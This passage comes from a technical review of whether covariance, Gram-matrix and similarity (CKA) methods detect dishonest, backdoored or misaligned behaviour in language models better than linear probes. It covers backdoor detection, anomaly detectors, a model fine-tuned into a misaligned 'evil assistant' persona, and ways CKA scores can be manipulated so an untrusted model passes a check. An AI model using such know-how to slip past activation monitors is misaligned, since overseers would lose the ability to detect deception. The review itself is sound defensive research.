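Dishonesty may also change how widely activations spread. Effective rank measures this spread by roughly counting the directions the activations use. A common definition is the exponential of the matrix entropy from the previous section. Two equal eigenvalues give an effective rank of 2, while eigenvalues of 16 and 1 give about 1.25.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) fine-tunes two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. The training does not require the second version to know the right answer, so Zolfaghari calls this "synthetic dishonesty" and does not claim that it involves intent.

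The effective rank differed greatly between model families, falling to about 1.06 in some layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B but staying between 60 and 234 in the two Gemma 2 models. These numbers show that Llama and Gemma organise their activations differently. They can't show whether dishonest activations spread more or less than honest ones, because Zolfaghari computed the effective rank from both together. Testing that would require computing it separately for honest and dishonest activations on the same questions.

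A rank close to 1 may have little to do with honesty, because a few outlier neurons with very large activations could also produce it. In one of the layers studied, 1% of the neurons accounted for 99.9% of the total activation energy.

First-order probes did appear to work extremely well, with an AUROC of 1.000 in four of the five models and 0.9997 in the other. But a control weakens this result too. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more versions on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty, and a linear probe could still tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Fine-tuning leaves a recognisable trace whatever the data contain. The direction of this trace overlapped little with the honesty direction, so the trace may not fully explain the honesty probe's success. But when Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the honesty probe's AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59.

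### Gram matrices of abnormal inputs

All of these probes need examples of deception, or at least of falsehood. Anomaly detectors need only examples of normal behaviour, which makes them attractive for detecting previously unseen kinds of deception.

Sastry and Oore (2020) used Gram matrices to detect images unlike those an image classifier was trained on. For each class, the detector records the smallest and largest values of each matrix entry across the training images. A new image gets a penalty for each entry outside the range for its predicted class. For example, if an entry normally lies between 0.2 and 0.5, a value of 0.8 gets a penalty of (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6. The detector rescales the penalties in each layer and adds them up. It also repeats the calculation with higher powers of the activations, so it is not purely second-order.

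Such a detector can detect an unusual combination of familiar features. Suppose all normal inputs resembled text B from the earlier example, whose two neurons are never active together. A test on averages would miss text A, but text A's Gram matrix would contain an entry of abnormal size.

An attacker plants a backdoor by adding training examples that pair a trigger, such as a small patch in an image, with a label the attacker chooses. The trained model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Beatrix, a backdoor defence, uses Gram matrices to detect triggers that vary from one input to the next. Such triggers may not shift the average activations in one consistent way, but they can still produce abnormal combinations of activations.

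### Finding a backdoor from a covariance

Spectral signatures, a 2018 method by Tran, Li and Madry, uses second-order statistics differently. It computes one covariance matrix from all the training examples with a given label, using one activation vector per example. Suppose a share ε of those examples contains the trigger, and the trigger shifts their activation vectors by δ. If both groups have the same covariance Σ, the overall mean moves by only εδ, while the overall covariance becomes

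Σ + ε(1 − ε)δδᵀ.

If 1% of examples have a trigger that shifts them by 10 standard deviations in some direction, the mean moves by 0.1 standard deviations. That shift could easily be missed by a test that compares means, or mistaken for ordinary variation between datasets. But the variance in that direction roughly doubles, from 1 to 1.99. Spectral signatures finds the direction with the most variance and removes the examples that lie furthest along it.

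The method fails if normal examples vary more in some other direction. For instance, the trigger's variance of 1.99 would not stand out if normal examples had a variance of 25 elsewhere. SPECTRE (Hayase and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by first estimating the covariance of the clean examples with methods that tolerate some contamination. It then uses this estimate to whiten the data, so that normal variance is about 1 in every direction and the trigger's 1.99 is the largest.

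In this example, the extra covariance comes entirely from a difference in means. Anyone who knew which examples contained the trigger could find the same direction with a linear probe. Covariance lets these methods find it without labels, but their success is not evidence that first-order probes can't detect backdoors.

### Mahalanobis distance and quantum entropy

The Mahalanobis distance also compares an input with normal data, but it gives every whitened direction equal weight, so random variation across many directions can hide a large shift in one. With 1,000 independent, normally distributed directions, a normal input has a squared distance of about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. Shifting an input by 5 standard deviations in one direction adds only 25 on average, so the distance separates shifted inputs from normal ones with an AUROC of about 0.65. A detector that used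 only the shifted direction would have an AUROC above 0.999.

SPECTRE's quantum entropy score uses a batch of test inputs to look for that direction. If h is a whitened activation vector and S is the covariance of the whitened batch, the score is

hᵀQh / tr Q, with Q = exp(α(S − I)/(‖S‖ − 1)),

where ‖S‖ is the largest eigenvalue of S. When α is 0, every direction counts equally, and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by a constant. As α grows, the directions in which the batch varies most come to dominate. In the backdoor example, α = 4 would give the trigger's direction about 55 times the weight of a normal one.

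EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, compared these detectors on language models. It fine-tuned Mistral 7B to answer accurately when a prompt contained a name from one group and to follow an unreliable rule when the name came from another group. It first gave the detectors easy questions with accurate answers, then tested whether they could identify the unreliable mode on harder questions with new names. The table gives the average AUROC overall, and separately for questions where the two modes would give the same answer and questions where they would give different answers.

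| Detector | Data available | All questions | Same answer | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Normal examples | 0.871 | 0.866 | 0.856 |
| Quantum entropy | Normal examples and an unlabelled test batch | 0.936 | 0.926 | 0.964 |

Quantum entropy did better, but it also used more data. A fair first-order comparison would give a detector the same test batch and let it use the difference between the batch mean and the normal mean. Quantum entropy's advantage also came mostly from a few datasets. Where activation-based detectors worked well, quantum entropy had an AUROC of about 1 and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of at least 0.988.

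Both detectors worked well even when the two modes would give the same answer, so they must have detected the names or the mode itself. EleutherAI used new names in the test to make it harder to rely on particular ones, but the detectors could still have picked up something that the names in each group had in common.

All the detectors struggled on two datasets. In one, the answer was "true" for over 95% of the easy questions and "false" for over 95% of the hard ones. A detector that looks for any departure from normal data cannot distinguish this harmless change from a harmful one. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) also points out that SPECTRE originally assumed a quite different setting, in which anomalies were rare and no trusted data were available.

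In EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update 2*, the detectors worked about as well on Llama 3.1 8B as on Mistral for arithmetic questions. On everything else, all of them did poorly, though quantum entropy did somewhat better than the others.

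## Does similarity between representations tell us about behaviour?

Similarity between representations is a poor guide to behaviour. Two models can arrange the same inputs in almost the same way even if only one of them encodes whether it is lying, and researchers can change a similarity score drastically without affecting a model's accuracy. The most popular score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is second-order, but it measures how well linear readouts of two networks agree, so it gives little evidence that second-order statistics reveal something linear probes miss.

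### From activations to a similarity score

Two networks are hard to compare neuron by neuron, because the neurons of one don't correspond to the neurons of the other. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares relations between inputs instead. Researchers give both networks the same inputs and take one activation vector per input. They measure the distance between every pair of vectors within each network, then correlate the two tables of distances. The correlation is high if inputs that are close together in one network are also close together in the other.

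CKA uses inner products instead of distances. Let X and Y hold the two networks' activation vectors, one row per input, after subtracting each neuron's mean over the inputs. The input-by-input Gram matrices are K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, and the score is

CKA = Σ_ij K_ij L_ij / √(Σ_ij K_ij² · Σ_ij L_ij²).

This is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, and it lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a network has one neuron, with activations 1, 1, −1 and −1 on four inputs. A second network has the same neuron and another with activations 1, −1, 1 and −1. The numerator is 16 and the two sums in the denominator are 16 and 32, so CKA is 16/√512, or about 0.71.

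*System identification of neural systems* (2023) notes that linear CKA is equivalent to a whitened form of representational similarity analysis under certain conditions. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) calls CKA one of the most widely used measures for comparing networks.

K compares different inputs, unlike the token Gram matrix, which compares the tokens of one text. CKA gives a single number for a whole set of inputs, so we can't use it to detect whether an individual answer is false. We could use it to learn about behaviour only if networks with different scores also behaved differently.

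### What the score ignores

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) popularised CKA in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, partly because some changes to a network's activations don't affect the score. These include rotating or reflecting the activation space, reordering the neurons, and multiplying all activations by the same constant. Adding a constant to a neuron's activations has no effect either, because centring removes it.

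Stretching one direction more than another changes CKA, although a linear probe could undo the stretching by adjusting its weights. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a score that ignored such stretching too would be useless for wide layers. If a score ignores every invertible linear transformation, it gives the same result for any two representations whose rank equals the number of inputs, which is possible whenever a layer has at least as many neurons as inputs. They also argue that the scale of a direction is meaningful, since networks trained from different random starting points develop similar high-variance directions.

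The disadvantage is that high-variance directions dominate the score. If u_i and v_j are the eigenvectors of K and L, with eigenvalues λ_i and κ_j, the numerator of CKA equals

Σ_ij λ_i κ_j (u_i·v_j)².

A direction with a tenth of the variance therefore contributes only a hundredth as much when both networks share it.

### A lie that barely changes the score

Suppose two networks share ten orthogonal directions that represent the content of a text, each with variance 1. The second network has one more direction, also with variance 1, whose activation is 1 when the model is lying and −1 when it is honest. With n inputs, the numerator of CKA is 10n². The Gram matrices have norms n√10 and n√11, so

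CKA = 10 / √110 = 1/√1.1 ≈ 0.95.

A linear probe on the second network detects every lie, while one on the first does no better than chance. Yet the similarity score suggests that the networks are nearly identical. The table compares this change with other changes to the second network.

| Change to the second network | CKA | New information for a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Add a lying direction with variance 1 | 0.95 | Detects every lie |
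| Add a lying direction with variance 0.1 | 0.9995 | Detects every lie |
| Multiply one content direction by 10 | 0.34 | None |
| Move one of 10,000 inputs extremely far away | About 0.0003 | Almost none |

Two representations can have a similarity score of 0.9995 even when they differ in a feature that perfectly detects lies. A score as low as 0.34 can also result from a change that any linear probe could undo.

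### Tests against real differences

Kornblith and colleagues tested whether similarity scores could match the layers of ten image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another should be the one in the same position. CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for methods based on canonical correlations. On transformers, all the methods did reasonably well.

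CKA also revealed a fault in an image network that was too deep. Over half of its layers were very similar to the last one. First-order probes gave the same result, as the accuracy of linear classifiers trained on each layer stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

In a harder test, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021, *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*) deleted principal components from a layer of BERT, a language model, starting with those that had the least variance. They counted the change as detectable once the original and altered layers scored as less similar than the same layer in two copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. At the last layer, the change was not detectable with CKA until 97% of the components were gone. By then, the accuracy of a linear probe for sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%).

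They then measured whether larger differences in similarity went with larger differences in accuracy. The table gives the Spearman rank correlation for the language models, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Procrustes distance is the distance between two sets of activations after one is rotated to match the other as closely as possible. PWCCA is based on canonical correlations.

| What varies between representations | Accuracy compared | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
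|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed | Probe for whether a sentence answers a question | 0.876 | 0.862 | 0.763 |
| Layer and pretraining seed | Probe for sentiment | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.829 |
| Deleted components and pretraining seed | Probe for sentiment | 0.751 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Model on sentences built to mislead it | 0.462 | 0.551 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Model on antonyms | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.204 |
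| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Model on numbers | 0.122 | 0.071 | 0.031 |

All three measures work well for comparing layers, which differ greatly. They do much worse in the last three rows, where the models have the same architecture and training data but respond differently to unfamiliar inputs. These comparisons are closer to telling an honest model from an occasionally deceptive one. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) also reports that no measure was consistently best across such tests.

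### Changing the score on purpose

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that CKA can easily change when function does not. They copied an image classifier's activations for 10,000 images, then shifted the copied activations for one class together in a direction that kept the classes separable. As the shift grew, CKA between the original and the copy fell to almost 0, although the same linear classifier could still sort both sets with over 90% accuracy. Shifting the activations for a single image far enough had a similar effect.

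Their theorem explains why. Shifting a group of inputs creates a direction of very high variance, which dominates the Gram matrix as the shift grows. CKA then approaches a limit that depends mainly on the share of inputs left unshifted and the effective dimensionality of the original activations. Language models may have the same problem, since a few outlier neurons can account for nearly all of their activation energy.

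Davari and colleagues also retrained a classifier to produce CKA scores of their choosing while keeping its outputs nearly the same. The original was 85.9% accurate. A version trained to make all its layers look alike was 85.5% accurate, and one trained to make them look different was 85.4% accurate. They also produced networks whose heat maps of CKA between layers looked like a Christmas tree or a carrot, with accuracy of at least 85.3%. The version with similar layers had shifted part of one class far from the rest, much as the theorem would suggest, although the training had not specified how to change the scores.

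These are deliberate manipulations, and Davari and colleagues say that some of them may not arise in ordinary use. They would matter if developers used CKA to check an untrusted model, because the model could pass without behaving as it should. Even without manipulation, networks that function similarly can have different representational geometry. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), CKA grouped networks by architecture on each of three tasks, even though networks with different architectures solved the tasks in similar ways.

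### Few inputs and many neurons

CKA is also biased upwards when there are few inputs. If two networks have d neurons each and their activations are independent random noise, their expected score on n inputs is roughly d/(n + d). With 5,120 neurons each, they would score about 0.98 on 100 inputs, 0.5 on 5,120 and 0.05 on 100,000. Real activations have far fewer effective dimensions than neurons, so the bias is usually smaller, but 100 effective dimensions and 100 inputs would still give about 0.5.

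The cause is the diagonal of each Gram matrix, which holds each input's inner product with itself. These entries are large and positive in both networks, and with few inputs they make up much of the total. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses an estimator that sets the diagonals to zero, which also lets researchers compute CKA in small batches. A study that compares a language model's activations on a few dozen prompts needs this kind of correction, or at least a baseline computed after shuffling the pairing of inputs between the two sets of activations.

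### CKA as an average of linear readouts

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, proved that CKA has a simple interpretation in terms of linear readouts. Give each of the n inputs a target value, and let z be the list of these values, for example 1 for a lie and −1 for an honest answer. The readout weights w maximise

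zᵀXw / n − (b/2)‖w‖²,

where the second term penalises large weights. The solution is w = Xᵀz/(bn), so the readout's predictions Xw are proportional to Kz. The same readout on the second network gives predictions proportional to Lz. The inner product of the two sets of predictions, which measures their agreement, is then proportional to zᵀKLz.

Now suppose z is random, with uncorrelated entries of variance 1. The average of zᵀKLz is then the trace of KL, which equals Σ_ij K_ij L_ij, the numerator of CKA. Dividing by the geometric mean of the two networks' average agreements with themselves gives CKA. CKA is therefore the agreement between linear readouts, averaged over random tasks and then normalised.

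These readouts are simpler than most linear probes. With equal numbers of lies and honest answers, the weights Xᵀz/n are half the difference between the mean activations of the two groups. Unlike the weights of a linear discriminant, they don't account for covariance. Harvey and colleagues show that penalising the size of the predictions instead of the weights gives a score based on canonical correlations. The readouts for that score are ordinary least-squares probes.

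If the CKA score is below 1, the Gram matrices are not proportional, so the two networks' linear readouts must give different predictions on some task. A low score is therefore not evidence of a difference that linear probes can't detect. A high score doesn't guarantee that the readouts agree on any particular task. In the lying example, they don't agree at all about lying, but CKA mostly reflects the ten content directions, and they agree perfectly about each of those.

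To study a particular behaviour, one could replace the random targets with labels for that behaviour. The calculation would then compare two linear probes, but training the probes and reporting their accuracy would be simpler. A nonlinear version of CKA could in principle capture more than linear probes do, because its readouts are nonlinear in the activations. However, Kornblith and colleagues found that a common nonlinear version gave similar results to linear CKA in most experiments.

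Harvey and colleagues also compared these readouts with Procrustes distance. If the distance between two suitably normalised representations is small, their linear readouts must agree closely on average, but the readouts can also agree closely on average when the distance is large. Procrustes distance is therefore the stricter measure, which may help explain why it tracked the deleted components better than CKA did.

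### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two networks can also look similar just because they process the same inputs. Two nearly identical photographs will usually produce similar activations in any network, even a random one. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues compared the first layers of two image networks whose weights they had scrambled with random noise. Their CKA similarity was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and its fine-tuned version, even though the second pair should have been much more alike.

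Their correction removes whatever part of each Gram matrix the inputs can explain. They compute a Gram matrix K₀ from the raw inputs and subtract a multiple of it,

K′ = K − αK₀, with α = Σ_ij K_ij (K₀)_ij / Σ_ij (K₀)_ij².

They do the same for L, remove any negative eigenvalues so that the results are valid Gram matrices, and compute CKA as usual. For example, suppose K = K₀ + A and L = K₀ + B, where K₀ has norm 3, A and B have norm 1, and K₀, A and B are mutually orthogonal. CKA is 9/10 before the correction and 0 after it, because the networks have only the inputs in common.

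In the experiment, the correction reduced the score for the random networks to 0.43 and the score for the fine-tuned pair to 0.72, so the fine-tuned pair scored higher, as expected. The original scores come from only 20 images, so the bias from using few inputs may have contributed to the score of 0.99.

The correction made the largest difference when Cui and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on different languages. They fine-tuned a multilingual model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, and expected it to change more for languages less like English, which had the most pretraining data. The rank correlation between CKA and language similarity was −0.23 without the correction and 0.72 with it. But the correction hardly helped predict which image classifiers would have similar accuracy on corrupted images, raising the correlation from 0.139 to 0.145.

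The method assumes that similarity between inputs adds linearly to the similarity produced by the network, which may be less accurate in deeper layers. It could also remove part of the behaviour under study. If a model lies mainly about one topic, the inputs on which it lies will resemble one another, and subtracting K₀ would weaken the evidence that the model treats them differently. Probes that use only relations among activations can also pick up the content of their inputs.

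### Word associations in language models

In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) used representational similarity analysis to compare language models' behaviour with their activations. They tested eight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,000 common nouns. In one task, the model was given a cue word and chose the two most related words from a set of 16. In the other, it freely named five words associated with the cue. Two cues counted as similar in behaviour if they led to similar responses.

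Averaged over models, layers and ways of extracting the activations, behavioural similarity correlated with activation similarity at 0.43 for the forced choices and 0.18 for the free associations. Schiekiera and colleagues think the correlation was higher for the forced choices because every cue was eventually compared with every other word, whereas free associations rarely overlapped.

So the arrangement of a model's activations reflects its behaviour to some extent, but it correlated much more strongly with the average arrangement in the other seven models (0.74). When Schiekiera and colleagues predicted activation similarity for new words from the other models and two older language tools, R² averaged 0.569. Adding both kinds of behaviour as predictors raised it only to 0.587. Most of what the analysis detects is therefore common to many models and probably reflects the meanings of the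 words. This makes the analysis less useful for finding what is unusual about one model, such as a tendency to deceive.

### Predicting when a trained-in behaviour returns

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest link between similarity and unwanted behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. In inoculation prompting, developers reduce this by adding an instruction during training that explicitly asks for the bad behaviour, then leaving it out when they use the model. The behaviour can still return if a later prompt resembles the training context.

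Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on five harmful datasets, with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average with no system prompt, and 48.1% with the training instruction. They then tried 18 system prompts, including some that sounded harmless, and tested whether similarity to the training context predicted how often misaligned answers returned. They ran a parallel experiment with 20 prompts on models trained to answer in capital letters.

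The main predictor is the cosine similarity between the activation vector at the last token of the prompt, before the model answers, and the average vector from training. The baseline uses a separate text-embedding model to compare each prompt with the training instruction. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each predictor and how often the behaviour returned.

| Behaviour | Model | Activation similarity | Text similarity |
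|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned answers | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Activation similarity was clearly a better predictor than the text baseline, though the baseline was easy to beat in the capital-letters experiment because prompts such as "Do not write in uppercase" are close in topic to the training instruction but mean the opposite. The correlations also rest on few prompts and don't show that the similarity causes the behaviour to return.

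This similarity is essentially a first-order statistic. If h is the activation vector for a prompt and μ is the training average, the score is h·μ / (‖h‖‖μ‖). Since μ is fixed, this is a linear probe with weights μ/‖μ‖, applied to h after rescaling it to length one. It uses no covariances and no Gram matrix of inputs. A second predictor, which compares each prompt with the training instruction on the same question, gave similar results, but it also uses a fixed reference vector for each question. Kwon and colleagues' results support using activations to anticipate behaviour, but they did not test a predictor based on covariance, so the results give no reason to prefer second-order statistics.

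## Do structure-only probes still leak the content of the input?

Structure-only probes, which use correlations, inner products or eigenvalues instead of the activations themselves, can still pick up the content of the input, such as a text's topic or wording. In the simplest case, they pick up nothing else. Classifiers could identify the object in a photograph from its texture matrix, and probes on neuron correlations could estimate the date and place a text was about. It therefore matters how much of a probe's success at detecting a behaviour comes from such content.

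### What each summary leaves out

Goodfire explains what the second-moment matrix discards by writing the activation matrix as X = UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. Each row of U belongs to a token, each row of V belongs to a neuron, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of singular values. Multiplying out gives

XᵀX = VΣ²Vᵀ and XXᵀ = UΣ²Uᵀ.

The token side, U, cancels in the first product, and the neuron side, V, cancels in the second. The table shows what each summary loses and what it still contains if each activation vector is the embedding of its word.

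| Summary | What it loses | What remains at the embedding layer |
|---|---|---|
| Second-moment matrix | Token order | How often each word occurs |
| Token Gram matrix | Which neurons were active | Length, order, and which words repeat or resemble one another |
| Eigenvalues | Both | Roughly, how varied the vocabulary is |

Goodfire concludes that the second-moment matrix captures relations within a sequence "without actually encoding the sequence itself". This is right about token order, because rearranging the rows of X leaves XᵀX unchanged. But the matrix can still reveal which tokens the text contains.

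### Counting words with a matrix

Suppose that the activation vector of each token is the embedding e_w of its word w, and let f_w be the share of the text's tokens that are that word. Grouping identical tokens gives

M = (1/T) Σ_t x_t x_tᵀ = Σ_w f_w e_w e_wᵀ.

A linear probe on M with weights W then has the score

Σ_ij W_ij M_ij = Σ_w f_w s_w, where s_w = e_wᵀWe_w.

Each s_w is a fixed number for its word, so the probe multiplies each word's frequency by a weight and adds up the results, just as a bag-of-words classifier does.

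The two four-token texts from earlier show how this can mislead. Suppose the first neuron responds to words about money and the second to words about crime. Text A contains "embezzlement", with the embedding (1, 1), and text B contains "money" and "murder", with (1, 0) and (0, 1). The other words have embeddings of zero. The means are equal, but the off-diagonal entry of M is 1/4 for text A and 0 for text B. The probe is detecting the single word "embezzlement", though it seems to have found two neurons that work together.

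A linear probe on the mean is also a bag-of-words classifier here, because its score is Σ_w f_w (v·e_w) for a weight vector v. In GPT-2, however, it has only 768 weights, so it can't score all of the roughly 50,000 tokens independently. A probe on M has 295,296 distinct weights, more than the number of tokens. Unless the embeddings are arranged in a special way, M determines the frequency of every token, and the probe can match any bag-of-words classifier. So a second-moment probe can use more of the input's content than a probe on the mean.

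Subtracting the mean doesn't solve the problem. The covariance matrix is

C = Σ_w f_w e_w e_wᵀ − Σ_w Σ_v f_w f_v e_w e_vᵀ,

so it still depends on the text only through its word frequencies, but now a linear readout also includes products of the frequencies of two words. A probe on C can therefore respond to whether two words appear in the same text. The correlation matrix is C after rescaling, so it too depends only on word frequencies.

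For example, if a text uses only the words a and b, with shares f and 1 − f, the covariance matrix is f(1 − f)(e_a − e_b)(e_a − e_b)ᵀ. Rescaling it to a correlation matrix removes f, and the correlation between any two neurons that vary becomes 1 or −1. The signs depend on which two words the text uses, so a probe could still recognise the pair.

Eigenvalues contain less information about the input. If the embeddings were orthogonal and had length one, the eigenvalues of M would be the word frequencies, but they would not show which word had which frequency. Matrix entropy would be the entropy of those frequencies, which is 2.30 for ten different words and 0.69 for two words used five times each. Real embeddings are not orthogonal, so this is only a rough guide, but it may help explain why Gram-based scores varied so much between subjects.

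The token Gram matrix keeps the most information about the input's content. Each diagonal entry is the squared length of a word's embedding, and with enough decimal places this number is usually different for every word in the vocabulary. Anyone with the model's embedding table could in principle recover the text in order by looking up each entry. A linear probe can't perform this lookup, but a more flexible probe could learn parts of it.

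### What changes in deeper layers

At later layers, a token's activation vector also depends on the tokens before it. We can write it as x_t = a_w + c_t, where a_w is the average activation vector for the word w over many texts and c_t is the effect of this particular context. Then

M = Σ_w f_w a_w a_wᵀ + (1/T) Σ_t (a_w c_tᵀ + c_t a_wᵀ + c_t c_tᵀ),

where w in the second sum is the word at position t. The first sum is the same bag-of-words classifier as before, with average activations in place of embeddings. The second depends on context, so word counts no longer determine M.

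The context term can carry information about behaviour, but also more kinds of content, such as the topic, the style, the speaker or the position of each token. A bag-of-words baseline is therefore a weaker test at deeper layers, and researchers should also compare the probe with a text classifier that uses word order.

### Signal without noise

Neuroscientists distinguish two reasons why the activity of two neurons can be correlated. Signal correlation arises because both neurons respond to the same stimuli. Noise correlation is the correlation that remains when researchers repeat one stimulus many times, and it can be a sign that the neurons are connected or share an input. For activities a and b and a stimulus s,

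Cov(a, b) = Cov(E[a|s], E[b|s]) + E[Cov(a, b|s)].

The first term is the signal covariance and the second is the noise covariance.

A language model run on a fixed text has no noise covariance, because running it again produces the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. The model may sample its next token at random, but once the text exists, the text and the weights determine every activation. All the covariation across tokens is therefore a response to the input.

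The correlations can still carry information about the model, because they depend on its weights as well as on the text. A model that represents a claim as false may respond to it differently from a model that represents it as true. But a study of one model has only one set of weights, so whenever two correlation matrices differ, the texts differ too. CKA has a similar problem, because similar inputs can make two networks look alike.

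### Inflated connectivity in brain scans

Brain imaging researchers have dealt with the same problem for years. They measure functional connectivity, the correlation between activity in different brain regions, but a task can create such correlations by itself. *Measuring functional connectivity using MEG* describes how a task changes activity in several regions at once, so their signals rise and fall together. This looks like increased connectivity even if each region is responding to the task separately.

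Suppose a task is on half the time and raises activity in two regions from 0 to 2. Each region also has independent noise with variance 1. The task adds a variance of 1 to each region and a covariance of 1 between them, so their correlation is 1/2 even though the regions never interact. Subtracting the average response to the task reduces the correlation to 0. If researchers underestimate the response and subtract only half of it, a correlation of 0.2 remains.

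Cole, Ito and colleagues (2018), in *Task activations produce spurious but systematic inflation of task functional connectivity estimates*, confirmed this inflation in real brain scans for two common measures of connectivity. They recommend removing the average response with a method that doesn't assume its shape. *The Brain’s Topographical Organization Shapes Dynamic Interaction Patterns That Support Flexible Behavior* applies this advice by estimating the average response separately at each time point after a trial begins, removing it, and computing correlations from what is left. The aim is to find regions that interact during a task, rather than ones that are merely active.

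Researchers could apply a similar correction to language models by estimating a_w from other texts, subtracting it from each token's activation vector, and computing the covariance of the remainders. At the embedding layer the remainders are all zero, so a probe that only counts words would have no information to use. At deeper layers the correction removes the first sum in the formula for M and the cross terms. Topic information would remain because topic also affects the context term, and the correction could remove useful signal if a behaviour depends on particular words. None of the studies of neuron correlations or covariance pooling described so far report this control.

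### Connectivity as a fingerprint

Even without a task, connectivity contains enough detail to identify people. Finn and colleagues established this in 2015, according to *Spine-prints* (2026), which applies the idea to the spinal cord. They matched scans of the same person across sessions with up to 95% accuracy among 126 people at rest. Later studies found that accuracy depends on factors including scan length and the time between scans.

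In *High-accuracy individual identification using a “thin slice” of the functional connectome*, Byrge and Kennedy (2019) analysed about 3,300 scans and found that as few as 40 of 64,620 connections were enough to identify a person. No particular connection or network was necessary, so deleting the most distinctive ones would not have prevented identification.

If answers to the same question appear in both the training and the test data, a probe could succeed by recognising the question, just as a detector of some illness could succeed by recognising patients whose scans appear in both. This may have happened in the TruthfulQA test of neuron correlations. Keeping only the strongest correlations, as some graph probes do, does not prevent it if a small share of them is enough to identify the text.

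### Recovering content from relations alone

Research on text embeddings shows how much content a set of relations can contain. A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole passage, and different models produce vectors that are not directly comparable. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, which translates embeddings from one model's space to another's without needing any passage embedded by both models. It learns to produce vectors that resemble the second model's real embeddings, to recover the original vectors when translating back, and to preserve the inner products between passages.

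For each translated vector, Jha and colleagues looked for the closest of 8,192 real vectors in the second space. For pairs of text models built on different networks, the closest vector belonged to the right passage 82% to 100% of the time. Without translation, the rate was about 0%.

The translated vectors also revealed some of what the passages said. For 9% to 36% of medical records, the ten closest of 2,673 descriptions included at least one of the patient's conditions, compared with 3% to 20% without translation. Jha and colleagues then used an existing tool to reconstruct the text of 50 company emails. For some pairs of models, a language model classified up to 80% of the reconstructions as revealing information from the original email. This kind of grading can be lenient and the reconstructions were rough, but they recovered some names, dates and financial details.

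*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) uses a simpler method that makes the role of relations clearer. It sorts the passages in each space into 20 clusters and computes the similarity between every pair of clusters, which gives two tables of 190 numbers. It then looks for the matching that makes the two tables agree best. For example, suppose the similarities in one space are 0.8 between tennis and football, 0.2 between football and tax, and 0.1 between tennis and tax. If three unnamed clusters in the other space have similarities of 0.78 (P and R), 0.22 (R and Q) and 0.12 (P and Q), the best match pairs P with tennis, R with football and Q with tax.

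Dar repeats this matching 30 times and uses the results to estimate a rotation from one space to the other. Later steps refine the rotation using the vectors themselves. The final translation found the right passage 96% to 100% of the time for all 20 ordered pairs of models. It took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor.

This works because a Gram matrix determines a set of vectors up to a rotation or reflection, and different models arrange passages in similar ways. A representation can therefore still reveal its content after the identity of the neurons is removed. However, both methods use tens of thousands of passages or more, and vec2vec failed almost completely when it had only 10,000 embeddings from one of the models. The Gram matrix of one short answer contains far less information. These results show that relations can carry content, but they don't show that any particular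 probe uses it.

### Riemannian pooling and its control

In *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings*, Konior, Quemy and colleagues (2026) tested a structure-only summary, which they call Riemannian mean pooling, on a dataset built to have no giveaways in its wording. A small network, the encoder, first maps each token's 768 BERT activations to 64 numbers. The method then measures how the encoder's output would change if each activation changed slightly, and turns these sensitivities into a 64 × 64 matrix for the token. Finally, it averages these matrices over the text with a method suited to matrices with positive eigenvalues.

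Each matrix depends on only one token's activation vector, so the method averages a nonlinear function of each token rather than computing a covariance across tokens. At the embedding layer, its output would also depend only on word frequencies.

The table gives AUROC for ordinary mean pooling, Riemannian pooling, and a control that averages the encoder's 64 outputs without computing any matrices.

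| Dataset | What the probe predicts | Mean pooling | Riemannian pooling | Average of encoder outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.731 | 0.782 | 0.754 |
| CREAK | Whether a common-sense claim is true | 0.646 | 0.685 | 0.664 |
| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 0.591 | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| FEVER-Symmetric | Whether a factual claim is true | 0.425 | 0.507 | 0.537 |

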